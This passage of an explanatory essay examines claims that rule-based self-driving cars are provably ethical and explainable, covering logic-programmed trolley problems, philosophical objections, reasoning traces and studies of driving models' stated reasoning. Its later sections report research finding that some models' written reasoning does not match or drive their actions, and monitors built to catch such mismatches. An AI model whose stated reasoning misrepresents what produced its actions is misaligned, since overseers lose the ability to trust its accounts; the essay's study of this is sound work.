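The last program would need a third option, doing nothing, before it could act. But every version has a constraint that eliminates any stable model containing an impermissible action, so each provably never does what its rules forbid. If such a proof were enough to make a program provably ethical, a program whose rules allow pushing someone off a bridge and one whose rules forbid it would both qualify.

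Dyoub and colleagues describe a project in which software agents care for two hospital patients, one on life support and the other on expensive pain medication. The project's researchers encoded several candidate codes of ethics and used a theorem prover to derive what each implied. Under the harshest utilitarian code, the agents end the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and delay the second patient's medication to save money. Under the most benevolent code, they do neither.

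Programmers can also build a moral theory into a program through the way they describe the facts. In an earlier trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, the description of each outcome labels the killing as intentional or unintentional. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has done the moral reasoning and the program only reads the label. Their own program works out from causes and effects whether a death is a means to an end, so the same rule can apply to new cases. This is an improvement, although a person still decides which events count as bad.

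The doctrine of double effect does not fully match people's moral judgements. *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018), a master's thesis, describes a variant of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back towards the five people, so the trolley will stop only if it hits the one person on the side track. Double effect forbids turning the trolley in this case, but 48% of participants in one experiment thought it permissible.

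### Disagreement, and what a guarantee can cover anyway

The trolley programs illustrate a general objection, that any proof of ethical behaviour is relative to a moral theory. A proof needs a single specification, but moral theories give different ones, and proving that the car meets one specification is no reason to prefer that specification to the others. Wright, in *A Kantian Course Correction for Machine Ethics*, accepts that people who share a theory can sometimes agree about particular cases, but calls disputes over which theory to adopt "notoriously intractable". Charisi and colleagues add that engineers who choose a set of principles are settling long-standing philosophical disputes ad hoc.

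Training a system on examples doesn't avoid the problem. Charisi and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which features of the examples the system will use. If these include the consequences of an action but not the motive behind it, the designers have already chosen between moral theories.

People who disagree about trolley problems can still agree about much of driving. Hardly any moral theory allows a car to hit a pedestrian on an empty road when it could easily have stopped. A guarantee that the car never does so would still be relative to a moral theory, but nearly every theory would require the same behaviour. Engineers can therefore prove that a car meets minimum constraints without a complete ethical theory. Most proven guarantees about driving, such as the RSS theorem about safe distances, are best understood as proofs that a car meets such minimum constraints.

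A minimum constraint rules out some wrong actions but doesn't identify the right one among the rest. A car could satisfy the constraint about pedestrians and still give every cyclist too little room. Adding constraints rules out more wrong actions, but each addition is likely to be more controversial than the last, and a long list may leave the car with no permitted action.

### Why approval is not enough

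If philosophers can't settle the rules, engineers could perhaps ask the people affected for their values and priorities, write these down explicitly and have everyone sign off on the result. Dennis and Fisher argue that such a system would still need its ethics verified and could not be assumed correct by construction, because people can approve every line of a description and still not want what the lines jointly imply. In their example, a smart home did not evacuate people from a fire at night because it would have had to use electricity, which had a negative value, as a means to the rescue.

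The printed version of this example seems to contain a second error, which Dennis and Fisher don't mention. Their formalisation requires every action to have at least one intended consequence with a positive value. The only consequence with a positive value is "people are safe", but the model lists "people leave the house" as the intended consequence of an evacuation. If values that the model doesn't list are zero, the house would not evacuate people even in daylight. Treating the use of electricity as a side effect, the remedy Dennis and Fisher now favour, would not change this. They call the printed model simplified, so their software may not have the same fault. But if such an error can go unnoticed in a paper about how easy these errors are to miss, that strengthens their case against relying on approval.

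The failure also depends on how the programmer defines "bad". Berreby and colleagues define an event as bad only if it violates a right. Switching on a light violates nobody's right, so their version of double effect would not have prohibited it as a means to the rescue.

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that one can try to prove about an ethical reasoner:

- **The implementation is correct.** The system applies its theory as written, for example by always choosing the least unethical option, as in the verified ethical ranking.
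- **The rules are the right ones.** The system gives the agreed answer in specific scenarios, such as the fire.

A proof of the first kind supports the second premise of the argument for provable ethics. Proofs of the second kind are relevant to the first premise and can be quite general. For example, a proof about fires can cover every combination of background conditions in the model, but it would not show that the house handles a burglary well.

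Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its user's preferences could store them as explicit rules and repeat a standard set of scenario tests whenever the rules change. If a car learned that its owner enjoyed overtaking cyclists closely, the tests could flag the new rule before the car used it.

### Words without sharp edges

People who agree on a rule may still disagree about what its words cover. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but an electric toy car is less clearly one. Hart called this feature of language open texture. He argued that lawmakers have to use general words, can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and haven't yet decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever applies the rule to such a case has to make a fresh choice.

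Driving law relies on words that require judgement. British law defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A camera can't detect carefulness, so a programmer has to replace the word with something measurable, such as leaving 1.5 metres beside a cyclist. Charisi and colleagues observe that a program can implement such a term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. A proof would then show only that the car leaves 1.5 metres. A car that passed a wobbling child on a bicycle at 50 mph, leaving 1.6 metres, would satisfy the rule, but few people would call it careful.

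Hart also imagined a world with a limited number of features, where lawmakers knew every feature and every way the features could combine. They could settle every case in advance, and applying the law would be mechanical. The models engineers use in model checking are worlds of this sort. A proof can cover every case in the model because someone has already replaced the vague words with exact ones.

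In ASP, the programmer can overlook a hard case because of negation as failure. Suppose a program classifies cars and lorries as vehicles and has no rule about toy cars. When a toy car appears, `not vehicle` succeeds, and the program treats the hard case as an easy one. A programmer could instead use the stronger negation to detect that the rules don't give an answer:

```
unsettled(X) :- not vehicle(X), not -vehicle(X).
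```

The car could slow down or request help when its rules don't settle a case. This wouldn't catch every error, because a rule can apply to a case and still give a result that its author would have rejected. The smart home's rules, for example, gave a definite but wrong answer.

Hart still considered rules useful. In most cases, nobody doubts what a rule requires, and an operational design domain can exclude some of the places where doubt is common. A motorway presents fewer hard cases than the street outside a school. Charisi and colleagues similarly recommend written principles for limited domains where designers can predict the context.

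### Judgement without a code

Some philosophers think rules would fall short of moral judgement even if their wording were precise. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that a mature moral outlook can't be reduced to a set of rules. In his view, however carefully someone writes down what they think virtue requires, they will meet cases where applying the rules mechanically strikes them as wrong. He explained that this happens because no general formula expressed what they thought in the first place, and not because they have changed their mind.

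The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applied this idea to autonomous weapons. On the account in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To make moral decisions of the right kind, a machine must replicate human moral judgement.
2. A machine follows step-by-step instructions that its designers have specified.
3. So it can replicate moral judgement only if an exhaustive list of principles can express that judgement.
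4. No such list can.
5. So a machine can't make moral decisions of the right kind.

The second premise is debatable for a learned planner, because nobody writes down the patterns the planner learns in training. The premise fits AUTO-DISCERN much better. Kothawade and colleagues also come close to accepting the first premise, since they want a system that works by "simulating the mind of a human driver".

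If McDowell is right, any moral rules that designers write into a provably ethical car will sometimes be wrong. A neural network might instead acquire something like uncodified judgement from examples, but the designers would then have no written moral rules to verify.

Supporters of logic programming can reply that rules with exceptions are much more flexible than the word "code" suggests. Suppose a car gives way to anyone standing at a crossing, and then repeatedly stops for people who are chatting with their backs to the road. An engineer could write:

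```
give_way(P)     :- at_crossing(P), not not_crossing(P).
not_crossing(P) :- facing_away(P), not blind(P).
```

The car now ignores people who face away from the road unless they are blind, because the direction a blind person faces is weak evidence of what they intend to do. The engineer could add further exceptions for small children and for someone walking backwards while filming a friend.

Each exception is easy to write once someone thinks of it. McDowell claims that the list of exceptions never ends, and ASP doesn't refute that. If a programmer misses an exception, `not` succeeds and the car follows the default with no sign that anything is missing.

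Jonathan Dancy, another critic of moral principles, argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) that the same fact can count for an action in one context and against it in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if you discover that they stole it from a library. Similarly, saving the passenger time normally counts in favour of overtaking, but it counts against overtaking if the passenger is chasing a frightened former partner in the car ahead.

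This example doesn't show that rules are impossible, because a program can represent the change:

```
favours(overtake) :- saves_time, not chasing.
against(overtake) :- saves_time, chasing.
```

Dancy's conclusion also depends on the claim that no finite set of rules could list all the contexts that matter. That is plausible for moral life as a whole, but less so for keeping a safe distance on a mapped motorway, where a fairly short list might cover nearly everything that happens.

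Another response is to learn the rules from particular cases. Dyoub and colleagues describe systems for medical ethics and elder care that use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning whose output is a logic program. Experts say which action is better in each of several dilemmas, and the system looks for rules that explain their answers. People can then read the rules and prove things about them. Learning from cases helps if experts can recognise the right answer but can't state a principle. It doesn't answer McDowell's objection, because the learned rules are still a code that may fail in the next case.

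Defenders of rule-based cars can also question the first premise of the argument about weapons. A car needs to drive acceptably in a limited set of conditions, not to know when to break a promise or forgive a friend. Human drivers, too, have to follow a written code, and driving tests don't assess whether their moral outlook is complete.

The comparison with human drivers is fair but limited. A written code works reasonably well for people partly because they use their own judgement in situations the code doesn't cover, and a court can later consider whether they judged well. A car that has only the code lacks the judgement to handle those situations.

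### Conforming to a reason and acting for it

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a further objection that would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice. Imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who attacks only legitimate targets. His actions conform to the rules of war, yet most people would find something seriously wrong with them. The argument is:

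1. In decisions about life and death, acting well requires acting for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't treat anything as a reason, because it lacks the necessary attitudes.
3. So a machine can at best do what the right reasons support, without doing it *for* those reasons.

An engineer writes a rule that derives `brake` from `pedestrian_ahead` to protect pedestrians' lives, but on this view the car that follows the rule doesn't brake out of concern for them. Improving the rules or replacing them with a neural network wouldn't give the car that concern.

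The second premise depends on what it takes to have a reason, which is controversial. For driving, the first premise matters more. If a driver stops at crossings only because of a dashboard camera, we may think less of the driver, but pedestrians are just as safe as they would be with a kinder one. Purves and colleagues accept that other benefits can outweigh the lack of right reasons, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

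The objection therefore bears much more on whether a machine should be praised as "ethical" than on whether a guarantee about its conduct is worth having. Dennis and Fisher similarly distinguish systems that explicitly reason about right and wrong, which they want to verify, from full moral agents, which could decide their own criteria. They hold the people who develop or deploy such a system responsible for making its reasoning ethical.

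### Rightful machines

In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) proposes a different source for the rules that answers several of these objections, building on Immanuel Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of virtue. Others may rightfully force someone to fulfil a duty of right, such as performing a contract, but not a duty of virtue, such as helping others in general, because people dispute what a duty of virtue requires in particular cases.

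Wright argues that if people are equals, nobody has the authority to impose their own ethical opinion on others in a dispute. But people who live together can't avoid disputes about their rights, so they need public institutions to settle them. The decisions of legitimate institutions take priority over anyone's private ethical judgement, including a car maker's. Wright therefore concludes that a moral machine must first be a rightful one.

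On this view, moral disagreement is less of a problem, because the law can settle a dispute without showing which moral theory is true. The view also does not require a machine to act for the right reasons. Someone who performs a contract only to avoid a lawsuit has still met the obligation, so a machine can completely fulfil its duties of right just by conforming to them.

The law itself can contain conflicts. In one of Wright's examples, one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping in front of military bases. Then somebody puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Standard deontic logic rules out such a conflict by definition, although it could easily happen. In ASP, one can represent it in the way Wright's thesis recommends:

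```
stop_sign.
military_base.
stop  :- stop_sign, not -stop.
-stop :- military_base, not stop.
```

Here `stop` means that the driver must stop and `-stop` means that the driver must not stop. The program has two stable models, one for each way of resolving the conflict. Wright considers this a suitable result because it shows a court or legislature what it has to decide. Wright also opposes building in the principle that specific laws override general ones, arguing that authorities, not programmers, should set priorities. Wright suggests that logics of belief revision may be better than defaults, because they make lawmakers' changes to the rules explicit, whereas defaults can leave conflicting rules in place indefinitely.

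This works well for drafting laws, but a car approaching the sign has to act before a court could rule. The thesis allows for additional control systems that would select a stable model when necessary. Those systems would need to include the kind of judgement that the law doesn't yet provide.

Wright's trolley programs also show how hard it is to keep a programmer's moral views out of an encoding. Wright distinguishes between a driver who can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and someone on a footbridge who can push a man in front of it. The law already gives the man on the footbridge a right not to be killed to save others. The driver has legal duties not to kill the one person and not to kill the five, because anyone in control of a vehicle must operate it safely. These duties are in true conflict, which the law has to resolve.

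In the printed programs, the difference arises mainly because the driver's program states `kill(maintain)`, meaning that staying on course counts as killing, while the footbridge program has no corresponding fact about letting the five die. A rule about prior duties is meant to explain when inaction counts as an act, but it does not affect the driver's result because the program contains no prior duty. Adding `kill(let_five_die)` to the footbridge program would give it a stable model that permits pushing the man. Wright criticises Pereira and Saptawijaya for deciding the cases by the way they encode them, and the criticism seems to apply here too.

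The driver's program also ignores the number of victims. It treats any act as a lesser evil than a murder, so it would give the same results if turning killed five people and staying on course killed one. Reversing the numbers does change the verdict in Berreby and colleagues' program. Both programs are small demonstrations, and these faults could be repaired, but a proof that either program follows its rules would not have revealed them.

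The thesis also applies the theory to a self-driving car. Five people are crossing a highway illegally and the car can't stop in time. It can either hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. In a state that holds the manufacturer liable for every death regardless of fault, Wright expects the manufacturer to program the car to swerve, because compensating for one death costs less than compensating for five. In a state where victims who were at fault can't recover compensation, Wright expects it to program the car to continue and kill the five. Wright holds that either state may rightfully enforce its law.

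This result is weaker than it appears, because the laws in the example determine who pays, not whom the car should hit. A manufacturer that chooses the cheapest outcome is responding to an incentive, and nobody has a duty of right to minimise a company's costs. To settle the dilemma, a legislature would have to specify what the car must do.

Wright's claim that the law can specify duties of right precisely also needs qualification. Law is often more definite than ethics, and somebody has the authority to clarify it. But the law itself uses words like "careful", and courts usually decide what they mean after an accident. The law also gives little guidance on many everyday choices, such as how much risk a car should shift from its passenger to a cyclist. A rightful machine could make such a choice either way without violating anyone's settled rights.

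Wright's proposal still makes the first premise easier to defend. One has to show that the rules are legitimate law and that the program encodes them correctly, rather than that the rules are ethical. Whether the rules are legitimate law is a question about institutions. Lawyers and engineers can investigate whether the program encodes them correctly, although Zin and colleagues' experience with translating traffic rules suggests that this won't be easy.

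### Whether the claim needs moral facts

The meaning of "provably ethical" also depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether any are true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the first premise means that the rules match these truths. A proof about the program can't establish this, just as a proof about driving rules can't establish that the next lane is empty. Engineers can check whether the lane is empty by comparing the program's facts with better measurements, but there is no agreed instrument for checking a moral rule.

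Moral disagreement doesn't refute moral realism, since one side may be mistaken. McDowell and Dancy, the most prominent critics of moral codes, don't deny that moral questions have right answers. They object that rules get some cases wrong, which is possible only if some answers are better than others. Their objection therefore assumes moral truth, or something close to it, as much as any claim to have programmed moral truth does.

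If there are no moral truths, no set of rules can be ethical in the realist's sense, and no car can be provably ethical in that sense. But people can still adopt a standard and prove that a car meets it, just as they can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves even though people invented the rules of chess. In this weaker sense, "provably ethical" requires an identifiable standard, a correct formalisation of it, and some reason for other people to accept it, but no moral facts.

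Wright's position lies between these two. Wright uses public law as the agreed standard, but also holds that people have a moral duty to obey legitimate law. Someone who rejected Kant's account of that duty could still want cars to obey the law, for instance because doing so makes them predictable.

Complying with a standard may be enough for a car, even if it would not be enough for a more general machine. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgements about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense". A program that checks whether an action complies with a standard makes no such judgement. But for a taxi that drives on the mapped streets of one city, compliance might be all that people reasonably want.

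Even on this modest reading, AUTO-DISCERN lacks the ethical standard that the proof would have to be relative to. So far nobody has named one, and no public body or group of road users has adopted AUTO-DISCERN's rules as one.

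## How the reasoning trace is made and what it explains

AUTO-DISCERN may be able to explain what it does even though nobody has adopted its rules as an ethical standard. Kothawade and colleagues call the system explainable because s(CASP) can justify each decision, and this claim is much easier to defend than their claim about ethics. How much a justification explains depends on how s(CASP) builds it and on what people want to know.

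### From a query to an English sentence

The reasoning trace is a tree with the query at the top. Each statement appears above the statements that s(CASP) used to establish it, and each branch ends at a fact, a numeric condition or a statement that no rule supports.

For an ordinary statement, the next level of the tree is the body of the rule that succeeded. For a statement with `not`, s(CASP) uses a dual rule, which describes how the statement can fail. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* sets out the construction. For example, any one of AUTO-DISCERN's three exceptions to accelerating is enough to make `neg_accelerate` true, so it fails only if all of them fail. With shortened names, the dual rule is therefore:

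```
not neg_accelerate :- not above_speed_limit,
                      not object_in_own_lane_within_10,
                      not red_light.
```

A tree that supports accelerating has a branch for each exception. But when a single rule with several conditions fails, the tree shows only one failed condition, even if there are more, because the rule fails as soon as one condition does. In one of the paper's examples, a program has two grounds for ruling out laser eye surgery for a patient, but the tree shows only that he is short of money.

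Fixed patterns turn the tree into English. The symbol `:-` becomes "because", a comma becomes "and", `not` becomes "there is no evidence that", and the minus sign becomes "it is not the case that". The default wording therefore distinguishes missing evidence from evidence of absence. If two statements depend on each other's failure, like the rules for swerving left and right, the output contains "it is assumed that". Programmers can also write their own wording and choose which statements to show.

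All this takes little time. On a program that advises doctors about heart failure, producing the tree added at most 15% to a running time of 0.34 seconds. A tool that explains Clingo's answers took almost two minutes on the same query, because it had to process 1,024 stable models, and it did not explain statements with `not`.

### The lane-merge trace

Kothawade and colleagues print part of a trace for a real street scene in which the car has to merge into the lane on its left. Rewritten in symbols, with line numbers added, it looks like this:

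```
 1  start_drive(410, 411)
 2    suggest_action(change_lane_left)
 3      action(change_lane_left)
 4      not neg_suggest_action(change_lane_left)
 5      select_action(change_lane_left)
 6        change_lane_left_conditions
 7          intent(merge_into_left_lane)
 8        not neg_select_action(change_lane_left)
 9          left_lane_clear
10            not neg_lane_clear(2, 10)
11              not class(X), for X other than
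                bicycle, bike, car, pedestrian
```

Line 1 is the query, and its numbers appear to refer to frames of the recording. Lines 2 and 3 list a lane change as one of the available actions.

Line 4 means that the program found no objection to suggesting the action. The paper prints no rule for this predicate, and the trace gives no reason below it. AUTO-DISCERN is supposed to pick the best of several acceptable actions, so it may compare them here, but the fragment doesn't show this.

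Lines 5 to 7 apply the default, which lets the car change to the left lane because it intends to merge. Lines 8 and 9 deal with the exception, which applies if the program can't derive `left_lane_clear`. The dual rule cancels the two negations, so line 9 looks like a positive observation, but line 10 shows that the lane counts as clear only because there is no evidence of anything blocking lane 2 within a distance of 10.

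Line 11 covers every kind of object except bicycles, cars and pedestrians, though it is easy to misread as saying that the lane contains none of these. To show that nothing blocks the lane, s(CASP) has to check every possible kind of object, and it can treat all the kinds the program doesn't name as one case before taking the named ones individually. A tree in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* has the same structure, with one branch for all days other than Tuesday and another for Tuesday. The printed fragment therefore probably stops just before the branches about cars and bicycles, which an investigator would most want to see. If this reading is right, the program could not treat a horse as blocking the lane, because it has no class for horses.

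For an engineer, one might rewrite the trace as follows:

> The program selected a lane change to the left at frame 410 by default, because the intent is to merge left. The exception did not apply, because the program derived nothing that blocks lane 2 within 10. This explanation omits the checks for cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and the comparison with other actions.

A passenger needs much less:

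> The car is moving left to merge. It has not detected anything close by in that lane.

The trace doesn't support telling the passenger simply that the lane is clear. A programmer can easily make this mistake when customizing the wording. In an example from the s(CASP) paper about a man who either goes to the opera or stays at home, the default output is that there is no evidence that "home" holds. With the programmer's own wording, it becomes "Bob does not stay at home". A programmer who did the same for AUTO-DISCERN would be telling the passenger that the lane is empty when the system had only detected nothing in it.

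### What the trace answers

Someone who asks why the car changed lanes may want to know which rules the program applied, why the car didn't do something else, what would have changed the decision, or why the rules are the right ones. The trace directly shows only which rules the program applied.

To find out why the car didn't brake, an engineer has to run another query. Tudor and colleagues explain that when a query fails, s(CASP) can justify the failure with the trace of the negated query. In the merge scene, the rule for braking when the left lane isn't clear fails because the program has derived that the lane is clear. The trace would also have to show that every other reason to brake fails, since any one of them would be enough to make the car brake.

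This doesn't work if braking was acceptable too. In the earlier crate example, the queries for braking and for changing lanes could both succeed, and then no failed query explains the choice. The choice depends on how the program ranks acceptable actions, which the trace can include only if programmers write the ranking as rules.

The first answer may also be incomplete. Suppose the car is above the speed limit and approaching a red light. A query about why it can't accelerate may return only the speed limit, because that exception comes first. Accelerating would still be unacceptable if the car slowed down, because of the red light, but the engineer would have to ask for further answers to discover that.

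To find out what would have changed the decision, an engineer changes the facts and runs the query again. s(CASP) can sometimes cover a range of cases in one query by leaving a number unspecified. If an object blocks a lane when it is less than 10 metres away, a query about a car at an unknown distance D can return the condition D ≥ 10. The engineer then knows that a car at 9 metres would have stopped the lane change and a car at 11 metres would not.

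Tudor and colleagues also describe abduction, in which the programmer marks some statements as possible assumptions and s(CASP) looks for assumptions that would support a conclusion. An engineer could use it to find what would have made the car brake. Someone has to choose which assumptions to allow, since "a pedestrian in the lane" is a more useful answer than "a different destination". Each answer also covers only one frame. If there had been a pedestrian in the lane, the car might have slowed several frames earlier.

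No query can establish that a rule is right. If an engineer asks why the lane must be clear for a distance of 10, the tree ends at that number. If the program calculated a stopping distance instead, the engineer could ask why it assumes a particular braking rate, but the tree would eventually end at something a person had put in.

The same is true of programs with openly moral content. Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, assign a number to each effect of an action and permit an action only if no available alternative has better consequences. They apply this to the trolley problem and propose using existing ASP methods to explain the verdicts. Such an explanation can trace a verdict back to the numbers but no further, because the numbers are inputs. Jedwabny and colleagues suggest that ethical planning differs from other planning with preferences in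 its critical need for explanations. If so, this is a serious limitation, because the numbers are what people are most likely to dispute.

### When an explanation is faithful

An explanation can be convincing without describing how the decision came about. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a system's reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. They define the strict form of faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites the reasoning. For reasoning with a single step, the definition reduces to:

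P(a | do(z = z′), o) = P(a | z′)

Here o is the observed scene, z is the reasoning, a is the action, and do(z = z′) means replacing the reasoning with z′. If someone changes the reasoning from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right even though the scene is the same.

A logic program passes this kind of test. If someone replaces `left_lane_clear` with its negation partway through the derivation, the query for a lane change fails, whatever the camera shows. The trace records the computation itself, so it can't contain a rule that the program didn't use.

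The reasoning trace can still mislead people about the road. If the system misses a motorcycle, the trace contains a false premise, and nothing marks it as false. The trace also can't include anything the program can't represent. If AUTO-DISCERN's facts have no term for a child looking at a ball across the street, the child's attention can't appear among the reasons, and the trace won't show that it is missing.

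Names can also mislead readers. A programmer chose the name `left_lane_clear`, which suggests more than the rule checks. The program would make the same decisions if the name were `p17`.

Finally, the trace explains the output of the rules, which isn't always what the car does. When a neural network generates the path, as in Wei and AbdAlmageed's system, even a perfect trace of the logical decision would not explain that path.

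### Rules learned from a trained planner

A learned planner has no written rules from which to print a derivation. One alternative is to find rules that imitate its behavior. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) did this for a simulated car in a small grid world with two pedestrians. The car had been rewarded in training for putting pedestrians' safety above both its passengers' safety and reaching its goal.

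The researchers recorded about 36,000 runs and turned them into 4,000 examples of what the car did and didn't do in particular situations. A program then searched about 300 possible rules for ones that fitted the examples. It found three, which covered about 70% of the examples:

- Move fast towards the goal if it is more than 1 cell away and a pedestrian in that direction is more than 2 cells away.
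- Move slowly if the goal is less than 2 cells away and a pedestrian in that direction isn't in the adjoining position, at distance 0.
- Move slowly if the goal is more than 2 cells away and there is a distance in that direction at which no pedestrian is standing.

Veronese and colleagues write that the rules reflect what the car had learned, which was to put pedestrians' safety first even if that meant driving more slowly. The last rule doesn't clearly support this, because it requires only that there be one distance without a pedestrian, which is almost always true. A reader might mistake its printed form for a requirement that there be no pedestrian ahead.

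The researchers also let the rules drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios, with the car moving slowly by default when no rule applied. The rule-based car reached its goal in fewer steps than the original and hit pedestrians about as often (0.07 and 0.077 collisions per run). But it averaged 0.33 collisions with obstacles, mostly under the default action, while the original had none. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the rule-based car performs better if one ignores the default action. However, better performance doesn't make the rules a better explanation of the original car, because they describe a car that behaves differently. They also leave nearly a third of the examples unexplained.

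Another approach is to generate an explanation after each decision, for instance by having a second model describe the manoeuvre. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, hope that explanations can supply the causal history of a car's actions, especially in critical situations. An explanation generated afterwards may not do so. A model that receives an image of a red light and a record of braking can write that the car braked for the light, even if the planner was responding to the car in front. Tudor and colleagues warn that a language model asked to justify its answer may justify a different answer or make something up.

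### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a sentence or more of reasoning, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then produce a trajectory. Because the text comes first, it could in principle guide the trajectory. NVIDIA reported in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that extra training improved the consistency between its model's reasoning and actions by 37%.

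That is an improvement, not a level of consistency, and other researchers have since tested several of these models directly. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the models' own reasoning and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether a car whose text announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. On one set of recorded driving events, their figures work out as follows:

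| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path matched stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

The effects are percentages of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

AutoVLA's path usually matches its reasoning text, but deleting the text affects the path more than twice as much as changing the decision in it. The match may therefore arise largely because the same scene influences both the path and the text. This illustrates Foutter and colleagues' proof that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

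The Alpamayo models respond more to a rewritten decision, yet their stated direction predicts the path no better than chance. This may be partly because Manalu and colleagues measured direction by the sideways position of the path's endpoint. On a right-hand bend, a car that nudges left within its lane can still end up to the right of where it started.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided this problem in *Drive the Thoughts* by having people compare Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with its trajectories in 150 cases. They first judged the reasoning without looking at the trajectory, and found it unreliable in 50 cases, mostly because it mentioned things that the images didn't support. For example, the text might describe a car in the next lane as being ahead. In the other 100 cases, the trajectory matched the reasoning 74 times.

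The reasoning was therefore both reliable and consistent with the trajectory in about half of the cases. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so this is not an estimate for ordinary driving. Trajectories that did not match the reasoning were unsafe more often, in 7 of 26 cases compared with 2 of 74 for those that matched. Yu and colleagues built monitors to detect mismatches while the car drives. The best one used lane information and flagged most of the unsafe mismatches, but false alarms were common.

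Experiments on whether the text has any influence on the trajectory give conflicting results. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained their own driving models and found almost no influence:

| Version of the model | Planning score |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 92.56 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 |
| Decision replaced by one from another scene | 92.39 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 |
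| Reasoning, but no text about the car's motion or route | 54.56 |

The models seem to have learned mainly to continue the car's recent motion, which works well over the three seconds the test covered. When Song and colleagues mirrored the record of the car's past sideways movement, the planned turn reversed. In every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

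*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result for Alpamayo-1.5 and calls the model's reasoning "ornamental". The trajectories hardly differed when researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene. But according to Yu and colleagues, *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that reasoning causally shapes the actions of Alpamayo-1.5, though not those of another model, ORION.

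VLADriveBench offers a partial explanation for the conflict. It tested Alpamayo in a simulator whose images differ from the model's training data, which probably weakened the model's vision and made the text more influential, so the paper treats its effect sizes as upper bounds. The conflict remains because CausalDriveBench found that the text had no influence on Alpamayo-1.5, even with the images and the car's past motion removed. The most defensible conclusion is that the text's influence varies with the model and the test, so it should be measured rather than assumed.

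*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce the reasoning text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. Such a model can generate text saying it will yield to a pedestrian but plan a path that doesn't. Developers can reward agreement between the text and the trajectory during training, but *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed constraints still come mainly from rule-based components outside the planner.

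### Explaining faults from outside the planner

A rule-based component can also explain what a learned planner did wrong without relying on the planner's own account. Klampfl and Wotawa used ASP to check a simulated car every 0.1 seconds against parts of United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Each rule derives a named fault. In slightly simplified form, one of them is:

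```
no_stopping_manoeuvre :- object_on_lane, collision_avoidable,
                         not stopping_initiated.
```

The explanation consists of the fault's name and the conditions in the rule. It shows which requirement the car broke, but not why the car's controller broke it.

After 41 successful unit tests, Klampfl and Wotawa ran 977 scenarios with each of four experimental controllers. The monitor distinguished between faults that might look alike to a passenger. If the car approached a stopping vehicle and still had enough distance to stop, the monitor reported a missing stopping manoeuvre. If the distance was already too short, it reported a failure to avoid a collision. Fault counts differed greatly between controllers. Those for failing to adapt speed ranged from 3,804 for a controller based on RSS to 222,306 for one based on the regulation's own performance model. These are counts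 of time steps, so a one-second fault counts ten times.

The explanations depend on the details of the rules. In the list of requirements, a car travelling at exactly the speed limit counts as speeding, but a diagram in the same paper applies the rule only above the limit. The simulation supplied perfect information about other vehicles, but the controllers didn't report whether they had started to stop. Klampfl and Wotawa therefore treated `stopping_initiated` as false throughout, so the monitor could report that a car had failed to start stopping when it was already braking. They expect some of the faults to disappear with controllers that provide this information.

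## What regulators and road users can do with an explanation

Klampfl and Wotawa's monitor identifies the requirement a car has broken, which could be very useful to a regulator. A trace showing why the car broke it would be even more useful. The approval rules that governments wrote in 2026 mostly require other things: an argument that the car is safe, evidence for that argument, and a record of what happened if something goes wrong.

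### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. There are two sets because countries belong to two separate treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 leaves each country to write the requirements into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that can't do so must tell the forum why. The technical requirements are the same in both, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

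Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected start of the rules about a month after the vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

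The rules require four main things of a manufacturer:

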